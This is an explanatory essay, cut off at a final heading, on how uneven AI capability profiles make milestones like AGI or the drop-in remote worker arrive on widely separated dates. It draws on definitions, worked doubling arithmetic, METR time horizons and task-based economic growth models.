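# Jagged AI capability profiles and the problem of single-threshold milestones

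## What uneven ability means and which milestones it affects

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working without human guidance, resolved 3% of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. When testers asked the same model whether two more books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps, it said no all three times. The shelf question comes from a test of everyday visual judgement presented in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026).

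An AI system is jagged when some of its abilities lie far above what people can do and others far below. A capability profile records a system's performance on each ability or task separately, without combining the results into one score. On GPT-6 Astra's profile, the 3% is a high mark because Bloom, a mathematician, chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open questions associated with Paul Erdős, and the four other AI models in the comparison resolved none. The shelf is a low mark, and averaging it with the 3% would not accurately describe the system's performance on either task.

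AI ability is uneven even within a single subject. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then already have produced a flood of results. He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly, and more results did follow. By late November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The same paper included a picture of coffee mugs that models from several companies failed to count correctly.

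### Where the idea came from

The observation is much older than language models. In *Mind Children*, a book on robotics, Moravec (1988) noted that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

Ten years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated the paradox by describing human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance rises over this landscape like a flood, with the water at the same level everywhere. Moravec held that computers, as universal machines, have uniform potential across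 all tasks, while people's abilities are uneven because they are strong in whatever long mattered for survival and weak in what did not.

Language models do not fit the picture of level water so well. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants access to GPT-4 and found that it improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on another, though the tasks might look about equally hard to the consultants. They called the boundary between the tasks it helped with and the one it didn't the "jagged technological frontier". The working paper appeared in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

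"Jagged intelligence" is a separate coinage. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase on social media on 25 July 2024. His example was a leading model that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy wondered aloud whether he had got the phrase from the paper without remembering. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to a mailing list on word histories, describes the exchange.

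The two terms have slightly different meanings. The consulting study defined its frontier by whether people did better or worse with AI, whereas Karpathy was describing what a model gets right or wrong by itself. Milestones such as "human-level AI" concern systems that work without a person, so Karpathy's sense is the relevant one.

### People are uneven too

Moravec's figures show how lopsided human ability is. He estimated that matching the brain's overall behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power, but that a person doing general calculation manages less than a millionth of one MIPS.

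A system that misjudges the gaps on a bookshelf can still outdo people on other questions about space. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments of where things are in a scene and how a movement would change the answer. People were right on 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, but on only 71.3% of questions about whether something fell within a given distance. GPT-6 Astra dropped less, from 94.2% to 85.6%. When the movement changed which object was nearer the viewer, people scored 54%, and all their errors were answers that had been correct before the movement. On the FlowBench-Real part of the test, GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human score in every category, while on FlowBench-Sim people led all the base models. These comparisons are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

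People's abilities are uneven too, but only machines are called jagged, because the human pattern of ability is the standard of comparison. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Karpathy's post as saying that some things work extremely well "by human standards" while others fail catastrophically by the same standards. Dell'Acqua and colleagues likewise measure jaggedness against expectations based on human capabilities. Someone who ranked tasks by how hard they are for GPT-6 Astra would find that people had the jagged profile.

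This makes the choice of human baseline important. A model that resolves open problems is far ahead of average adults in all of mathematics, but in August 2026 the same model looked mixed when compared with Gowers and other leading mathematicians. A claim that a system is "above human level" at something is incomplete without a stated comparison group.

Human skills tend to go together, which makes the human pattern a useful standard for measuring ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but that this is not true of AI systems. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that many attribute this correlation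 to a general factor called *g*, while the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan and others dispute that explanation. Whatever the explanation, an employer can treat a good examination result as evidence about work that the examination did not cover. The same inference is much weaker for an AI system, so anyone who wants to announce that a general milestone has been reached must either test a great many tasks or guess about the ones left out.

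### The milestones and their wording

A single-threshold milestone is reached on the date a system first meets one defined level of capability. Much of the argument about AI timelines depends on a few of these milestones, and their definitions differ in how much human work a system must be able to do.

In its charter OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition says "most", a system could meet it and still be very bad at a large minority of jobs. The charter does not say whether to measure work by tasks, hours or pay, and an uneven system could pass on one measure and fail on another. The definition dates from 2018, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shift the emphasis from a future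 AGI towards the present. Altman had already said in 2024, as Scientific American records, that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time". Others still treat it as one, and in September 2026 there were public claims that AGI had arrived.

Surveys of AI researchers use a far stricter definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which drew on 352 responses, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) kept the wording for its survey of 2,778 researchers. It told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to judge whether the machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. Because the definition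 covers every task, including physical ones, the date depends entirely on the capability floor, the level a system reaches on its weakest relevant abilities. A single difficult task can therefore delay the milestone for decades.

The "drop-in remote worker" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* describes it as an agent that joins a company, "is onboarded like a new human hire", messages colleagues, uses the company's software and spends the equivalent of weeks finishing a large project independently. Such an agent must be able to do a whole job, though only one that a person could do remotely. The essay's claims vary in scope. Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is one occupation, but elsewhere expects AGI by 2027 to automate "basically all cognitive jobs".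 A system with an uneven profile could satisfy the narrower claim years before the wider one.

Aschenbrenner also argues that this line matters because economic value might jump when AI crosses it, even if the underlying abilities grew steadily. He calls this jump a "sonic boom". Before the drop-in worker exists, a firm has to change its workflows and build infrastructure around the models to get value from them. Once it exists, the firm can simply add it to the staff. This argument depends on the weak spots disappearing at roughly the same time. Situational Awareness acknowledges that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven" but attributes most of its limits to fixable handicaps, such as lacking long-term memory and being unable to use a computer. If some weaknesses outlast the others, firms will keep reorganising work around them, and much of the value will arrive before any system qualifies as a drop-in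 worker.

Definitions of AGI have changed as the strengths and weaknesses of machines became clearer. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that replaces the single threshold with several, running from "No AI" through five grades of performance up to "Superhuman". They did not specify which tasks a system must pass to reach each grade.

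### Tasks, jobs and shares of tasks

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as screening a list of citations. A job is a set of tasks that depend on one another, plus the work of combining them. Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, gives the example of a consultant, who does analysis and makes slides but also has to get agreement from the many parties involved and understand the unwritten rules that determine what people need.

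Mollick's best example is Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish the scientific consensus on a topic. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve of them in two days, which would traditionally take about twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or write to a study's authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of errors in the reviews, but a person still had to deal with them. Tasks like these, which AI cannot do and which limit an otherwise automated process, are called bottleneck tasks.

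Survey respondents evidently see a large difference between tasks and jobs too. Besides asking about every task, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. This is odd, since a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The survey team do not know the reason, but they suggest that the wording may have steered people, that thinking through particular occupations first may have changed their expectations, or that some respondents pictured physical work, or actual adoption, only when the question mentioned occupations. At the least, the 69-year gap is a reason not to read a forecast about tasks as one about jobs.

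The task fraction is the share of tasks, weighted by number, hours or pay, that AI can do or does do. Some of the milestones are thresholds on this scale. If *f*(*t*) is the fraction AI can do at time *t*, then OpenAI's "most" is reached roughly when *f* passes one half, and high-level machine intelligence when *f* reaches 1. The choice of weights can matter a great deal at one half, but it doesn't matter at 1, because AI can do every task.

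The drop-in worker milestone depends on where a system's failures fall, so it is not a point on this scale. For example, ten jobs might consist of ten tasks each, and a system might be able to do 90 of the 100 tasks. If all ten failures are in one job, the system can take over the other nine, but if each job contains one failure, it can take over none. Those scattered failures might share a cause, such as the inability to learn new tasks permanently, which One Useful Thing lists among the main weaknesses of language models. One technical fix would then raise the number of automated jobs from zero to ten, while the task fraction rose by ten points.

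Unevenness on its own need not block any of these milestones. Mollick discusses a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI ability grows so fast that even its weakest parts end up above the human level, so the jagged edge no longer matters for comparisons with people. Mollick doubts this will happen, because weaknesses such as memory may prove harder to fix than researchers expect. The evidence has to settle three questions. The first is whether the profile of AI systems is becoming smoother. The second is how far unevenness blurs the date on which "human-level AI" or an AI remote worker arrives, since a blur of months would matter much less than one of decades. The third is whether forecasters would do better to model the task fraction over time than to name a date.

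## The argument that one threshold has no single date

In a 2026 essay on the term AGI, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says she thinks different definitions of "human-level AI" are likely to be met at widely separated dates, because progress has been jagged and AI's abilities haven't all risen together. If AI had moved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have matched people at some tasks, most tasks and all tasks at roughly the same time, and the choice of definition would hardly matter.

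Several of the definitions she lists sound alike but differ. Google DeepMind's definition covers "most" cognitive tasks, while the one from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, covers every cognitive capability that people have. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skills outside its training data. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, whose extent is unimportant from far away. In the early 2000s, "AGI" was a useful contrast to narrow systems that could filter spam or read zip codes, and nobody needed a more exact meaning. Current systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. She notes that serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

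Those announcements are weak evidence by themselves, because the people involved may also have disagreed about what the systems could do. Verdicts based on named definitions are more informative. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* checked much newer models against four prominent definitions and concluded that they met none of them. If both verdicts are right, the loosest definition was met more than two years before any of the other four.

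Some definitions of AGI also measure different things, so further progress will not necessarily make them agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five types of definition and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and Chollet's approach, which measures learning efficiency, did not support the claim. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another assessor might disagree. After an essay in *Nature* said that AGI had arrived, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) replied that the term has historically meant flexibility in the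 real world, which high benchmark scores do not establish.

### An invented example and its rule

A made-up example shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose "human-level" depends on four abilities, which in January 2026 stand at 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 times the human level, and each doubles every year. The table gives the date on which the system becomes "human-level" under five readings of the phrase, both for this rate and for a doubling every 3.6 months.

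| Reading of "human-level" | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Any one ability | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| Half of the abilities | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Geometric mean of the four | Mid-2026 | February 2026 |
| Three of the four | January 2027 | April 2026 |
| All four | January 2028 | August 2026 |

The geometric mean of the four levels, which is the fourth root of their product, is about 0.71 in January 2026, half a doubling short of 1. With yearly doubling, it reaches 1 in about July 2026. An ordinary average gives more weight to the strongest ability, so it starts at 0.94 and reaches 1 in early February. Even the choice between two kinds of average moves the date by about five months.

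The general rule follows from the formula for steady doubling. If ability *i* stands at *a*ᵢ times the human level now and doubles every *D* years, its level after *t* years is *a*ᵢ × 2^(*t*/*D*). This equals 1 when *t* = −*D* × log₂ *a*ᵢ. Subtracting the crossing date of a strong ability *i* from that of a weak ability *j* gives

gap in dates = *D* × log₂(*a*ᵢ / *a*ⱼ).

The gap in dates is therefore the gap in level, measured in doublings, divided by the number of doublings per year. In the example, the strongest ability is eight times the weakest, a gap of three doublings. If abilities double once a year, the dates are three years apart, and if they double every 3.6 months, the dates are about 11 months apart. Faster progress brings the dates closer together, but the system still has to improve eightfold between the earliest and the latest.

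The rule also explains why the cloud used to look so small. In January 1996, assuming the same steady growth, the dates in the yearly column would have been 29 to 32 years away, and few people would have argued over the difference. In January 2026, the earliest date is a year in the past and the latest is two years in the future.

METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were doubling every two to six months, while in March 2025 horizons for operating a computer were about 50 times shorter. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, so if computer use improved at the same pace as the other domains, it would reach any given horizon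 between 11 and 34 months after them.

That estimate could easily be too high. In one computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures, so a fix for clicking could close much of the gap at once. The range is probably wider for the economy as a whole. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range is about ten doublings, or a little over three years at four months per doubling.

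The rule's weakest assumption is that every ability improves at the same rate. If the weakest of the four invented abilities doubled only every three years, the system would reach human level on all four in January 2032 instead of January 2028. If that ability stopped improving, the system would never get there. Rates differ in practice. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong forum post responding to Toner's essay, puts the general doubling time at around 100 days, but at a little over a year for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. At those rates, one ability grows about twelvefold in a year while the other does not quite double. This weakness may not matter much, since users can usually let a model write out its reasoning, but a similar difference in an ability that a job depends on would widen the gap between that ability and the others every year.

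Even a perfectly smooth system would not give a single date, because definitions also compare AI with different people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one definition that requires doing most professions as well as a typical human and another that requires matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best professionals were four times as good as typical ones, a smooth system whose ability doubled every year would meet the second definition two years after the first. Toner's argument about jaggedness is right, but it explains only part of the spread in dates.

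Toner suggests "superintelligence" as a replacement term when people want to discuss AI far beyond today's. She admits that this concept is also fuzzy, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful. The LessWrong post disagrees, because developers could scale existing systems to superintelligence fairly easily in domains where results are quick to verify. This seems a good objection. Toner's rough definition is AI far smarter than humans "in most or all ways", and AI would reach "most" and "all" on different dates.

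### Whether any threshold coincides with an effect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a separate argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They hold that no capability threshold, however carefully defined, would bring sudden economic or safety effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the consequences were immediate. They say a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

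Their economic reasoning concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt laws. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. On safety, they distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. A system may be capable of designing an experiment, but it has the power to run it only if someone gives it access to a laboratory. They conclude that people can keep control at any level of capability by limiting what systems may do unsupervised.

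Most of this argument does not depend on jaggedness. Even if a system were exactly as good as a skilled person at every cognitive task, companies would still need time to adopt it, and regulators could still forbid it to run medical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor mention jaggedness only in passing, when they say that AI will probably transform society long before it resembles people in every respect.

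But a smooth system would weaken the economic part because, as with Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, firms would have to reorganise much less work. Todd defends the human-level line on similar grounds. He argues that AI narrower than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like additional workers and might cause explosive economic growth. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly expect very jagged systems to complement human workers. They think smoother systems might have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people for the same quality of work, after which firms could replace workers rapidly. They offer no data for this hypothesis. If it is correct, jaggedness is one reason to expect gradual effects, and a smooth system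 would be more likely to produce the sudden change that Narayanan and Kapoor rule out.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one possible exception. AI that improved its own successors could speed up AI research without limit, which might have some sudden effects even if adoption stayed slow, and they want early warning systems for it. They note that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability, since a system could have it without being AGI, or be AGI without having it. The exception is important for jagged systems because a model might become good enough at AI research to improve its successors while still poor at many other things. One part of the capability profile could therefore contain a threshold that matters even if the profile as a whole has none.

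### AGI as a capability floor

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI to stay jagged but want to keep the term AGI. They argue that human-level AI need not be human-like, and they treat AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes above it. They propose reporting an index of jaggedness alongside the floor. On this reading, the system in the invented example becomes AGI in January 2028, when its weakest ability reaches the human level. By then, its other abilities are at two, four and eight times that level.

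The floor builds on *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 DeepMind scale that rates a general system by the minimum performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" means the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The grades describe what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI corresponds to "Emerging", the grade below Competent, while several older definitions correspond to Competent and OpenAI's economic definition to Exceptional. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may simply have different grades in mind, and they can use the scale to specify which.

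The word "most" remains vague. Morris and her co-authors decline to name the share of tasks that a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people are not consistent across all tasks either. In the invented example, requiring four abilities instead of three moves the date by a year. The scale's rules on failure are also in tension. A tester can show that a system has not reached a grade by finding one thing that people can typically do and the system cannot, yet a system can reach the grade while failing some tasks. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the bookshelf could therefore count as a disproof or as a tolerable exception.

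The floor also depends on which abilities are on the list. As an illustration, the 2026 paper compares two Gemini models on one mathematics test and one test of visual reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average on the visual test, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.47 above. Both models scored well above the human average in mathematics, so the floor across the two tests rose above the human average with Gemini 3 Pro. Adding a third test on which Gemini 3 Pro did badly would have lowered the floor again.

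*A Definition of AGI* (2025) deals with this problem by fixing the list. It compares AI with a well-educated individual on specific cognitive abilities, which Todd counts as ten. GPT-5 scored 57%, where 100% is the human level. It was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. A fixed list makes the date much easier to determine, but Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test. The definition also leaves out physical skills and, by the paper's own account, does not directly predict automation, so an employer would learn little from the date on which a system reached 100%.

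Another fix is to grade breadth. *Levels of AGI* divides systems only into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace this division with five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the lowest as mastery of a single task and the highest as the full range of human cognitive tasks. The fourth level covers the majority of human cognitive domains. This distinguishes "most" from "all", which a single "general" category does not, but someone still has to decide what counts as a domain.

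None of these proposals settles who "human" refers to. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. *Levels of AGI* compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a writing test, for example, leaves out people who cannot read. Todd supports this choice because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. But the standard is demanding when applied to most cognitive tasks at once. No one is better than the median professional at law, programming, translation and most other skilled work all at once, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any person. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this by using one educated individual as its reference, which makes it less informative about professional work.

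The floor is probably most useful as a minimum condition. Morris and colleagues think that models with a low floor are unlikely to change society much, however high their spikes, because a system needs some memory and planning before its mathematical ability can have much effect. They also accept that spikes in the right places could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. A forecaster who knew only the date the floor reaches AGI would therefore miss some of the largest effects.

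### Milestones defined by what AI does

Several writers prefer milestones defined by the effect they care about. Toner suggests milestones such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Todd's list includes automating coding, automating scientific research, and doing most economically important remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person. He also cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose "Automated Coder" could replace the whole software engineering staff of a leading AI project.

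These milestones have more precise dates because fewer abilities count towards them. Removing abilities from a list can narrow the range of crossing dates but can never widen it. For example, a system that cannot judge gaps on a bookshelf might still be an Automated Coder. Milestones defined by broader effects benefit less from this. The term "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined as AI capable of causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution, covers systems that are brilliant at science and poor at most other jobs. But as Todd notes, it doesn't specify which abilities would be transformative.

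"Automate" can be as vague as "most". To make it precise, Todd proposes counting AI research as automated once stopping the AI would slow progress more than firing all the human researchers would. This test works for a jagged system because the AI does not have to do every research task. AI research could therefore count as automated while people were still indispensable to it, for instance because they handled a few bottleneck tasks.

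The drop-in remote worker is also an effect-based milestone, but a broad one, because a remote job can involve almost any cognitive ability. In a talk published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner (2025) grants that something like it may eventually exist, but asks whether other kinds of AI will have transformed everything else first. In the invented example, AI surpasses people at one of the four abilities three years before it matches them at all four, so firms that waited for the complete worker would lose three years of using AI for that ability. Toner would prefer that forecasters study the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them.

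Milestones defined by effects are also hard to test for. If a milestone is defined by what AI could do, someone has to judge whether a system could replace a worker before any firm has tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a category error to test this in a laboratory, because performance in a job depends on how the workplace and the law treat the system. If a milestone is defined by what AI has done, its date also depends on regulation and adoption, and is known only afterwards.

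The work itself also changes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as AI makes some tasks cheap, those tasks lose value and people move to others. Suppose AI can do tasks worth 60 of every 100 dollars of work, which would satisfy a definition based on "most economically valuable work". If the price of those tasks then falls by 90%, they are worth 6 dollars, the rest are still worth 40, and AI's share by value is 13%. The system would have passed the threshold and then fallen below it without losing any ability.

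## Models that count the share of tasks automated

Economists who model automation usually divide an economy's work into tasks, let machines take over more of them over time, and calculate how this affects output and wages. The main variable in these task-based models is the task fraction *f*, the share of tasks automated, which ranges from 0 to 1. Such a model can describe decades of automation without including a date for human-level AI.

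The economist Joseph Zeira started this line of research in 1998. In his model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income and speeds up long-run growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the approach to AI and added an effect that restrains growth. As machines make some tasks very cheap, spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". This effect also helps to explain why, as the paper notes, American growth rates and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although Zeira's model predicts that automation should have raised both.

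Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, brought task fractions into AI forecasting. Davidson starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and asks how long it would take to reach 100%. The answer depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run, adjusted for better software. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the work, gives it as a product:

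effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of Davidson's work, gives a best guess that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of cognitive tasks. If software efficiency doubles, computation per dollar rises by half and spending doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold annually and reaches that factor in about five years. Davidson expects growth to speed up as spending rises and AI takes over some of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the resulting prediction as about three years, which requires growth of about 22-fold a year. It compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The review refers to 20% of human jobs, whereas Davidson counts cognitive tasks,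 and the two can differ a great deal.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation that anyone can run online, extends the approach to all labour. Its task fraction stays at a starting value *f*₀ until effective compute *C* comes within a certain distance of *T*, the amount needed to automate everything. If that distance is a factor of 10^*G*, then between the two points

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 − log₁₀(*T*/*C*) / *G*).

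If AI can do 20% of tasks with a ten-thousandth of the effective compute needed to do them all, which is close to Davidson's numbers, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of all tasks. AI can then do 40% of tasks with a thousandth of the final requirement, 60% with a hundredth and 80% with a tenth.

These models represent unevenness with the gap *G*. If every task needed the same amount of compute, *G* would be zero and AI would become able to do all of them on the same day, so a single-threshold milestone is a special case of the task-based model. A wider gap means a longer period in which AI can do some tasks but not others. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of four powers of ten makes that period four years long.

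The models represent only part of what people mean by jaggedness. GATE ranks all tasks in a single order of difficulty, so a system that can do one task can also do every easier one. This is the same picture as Moravec's rising water, with compute as the water level. A system that resolves an Erdős problem but misjudges a bookshelf fits this order only if visual judgement needs more compute than research mathematics. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) allows for more variety by giving each task its own supply of data. In this model, cheaper computing and better algorithms help machines at all tasks equally, while differences in task-specific data may explain why AI performs better on some of them.

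### Why most of the gain comes near the end

To get from a task fraction to economic output, a model needs a rule for combining tasks. The usual rule depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that the economy performs, and the tasks fill the interval from 0 to 1, then output is

*Y* = (∫ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) d*i*)^(σ/(σ−1)).

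When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, every task is essential. Total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts, because the scarce tasks limit it.

If the elasticity is 0.5, for example, the inner exponent is −1 and output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*Y*ᵢ. At the start, people do one unit of every task and output is 1. Machines then take over a fraction *f* of the tasks and perform them without cost or limit, so 1/*Y*ᵢ is zero for those tasks. The workers all move to the remaining 1 − *f*, where each task gets 1/(1 − *f*) units of labour and 1/*Y*ᵢ is therefore 1 − *f*. Since these tasks make up 1 − *f* of the total, the average over all tasks is (1 − *f*)², and output is 1/(1 − *f*)².

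For other elasticities σ, the exponent 2 becomes 1/(1 − σ). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the same term for a fixed amount of labour concentrated on fewer tasks. The table also includes a case in which workers cannot move.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
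| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 720 |

GATE assumes by default that workers move freely. Epoch AI also offers the version without any movement and calls it extremely conservative.

In every column, most of the increase comes late. Suppose the task fraction rises by ten percentage points a year, workers move freely, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output grows by 23% in the first year, when automation reaches 10%, and by 300% in the ninth, when automation goes from 80% to 90%. During the tenth year, output grows without limit. So a task fraction that rises linearly can still produce something like a threshold in output, close to the point where AI can do everything. Replacing the question "when will AI reach human level?" with a smooth curve for *f* would still require predicting when the last few percent of tasks will be automated.

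The figures depend heavily on machines working without cost or limit. If machines instead supply ten times the original amount of each automated task, output is 10 when they can do 90% of tasks and only 10.9 when they can do 99%, even if workers are divided among tasks in the best possible way. The amount machines can supply now limits output, so automating more tasks adds little. The late surge requires both automating a high share of tasks and having a great deal of computing power to run the systems. GATE tracks these separately, as the set of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each.

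Automating a task may also have little immediate effect. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. They used an AI research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic.

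Jones and Tonetti have somewhat better evidence that σ, the elasticity between tasks, is low. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ and use 0.3. They also observe that chips now carry 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When the elasticity is below 1, the price of an abundant input falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks.

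Growth then depends on how fast the remaining tasks are automated. In one of their simulations, which continues broad historical patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite in about 2060, but only once the last of the "weak links" is automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are largely why economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to happen earlier and so puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

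People who accept the same formula can still predict very different output if they disagree about *f*, the share of tasks automated. At an elasticity of 0.3, someone who expects AI to do half of all tasks by a given year predicts that output will almost triple, while someone who expects 99% predicts a 720-fold increase. Farboodi and colleagues find that, if automation eventually becomes complete, labour's share of tasks shrinks as a power law in time. If the share were 1/*t* after *t* years, for example, it would reach 10% in year 10 but 1% only in year 100. In GATE, by contrast, *f* reaches 100% at a specific amount of compute. The models differ most over the last tasks to be automated, where output is most sensitive to *f*.

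Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because a chain can fail when someone damages a single link. A system that was superhuman at software engineering and poor at everything else could help an attacker break into the financial system while the share of tasks automated was still low.

### Bottlenecks inside a job

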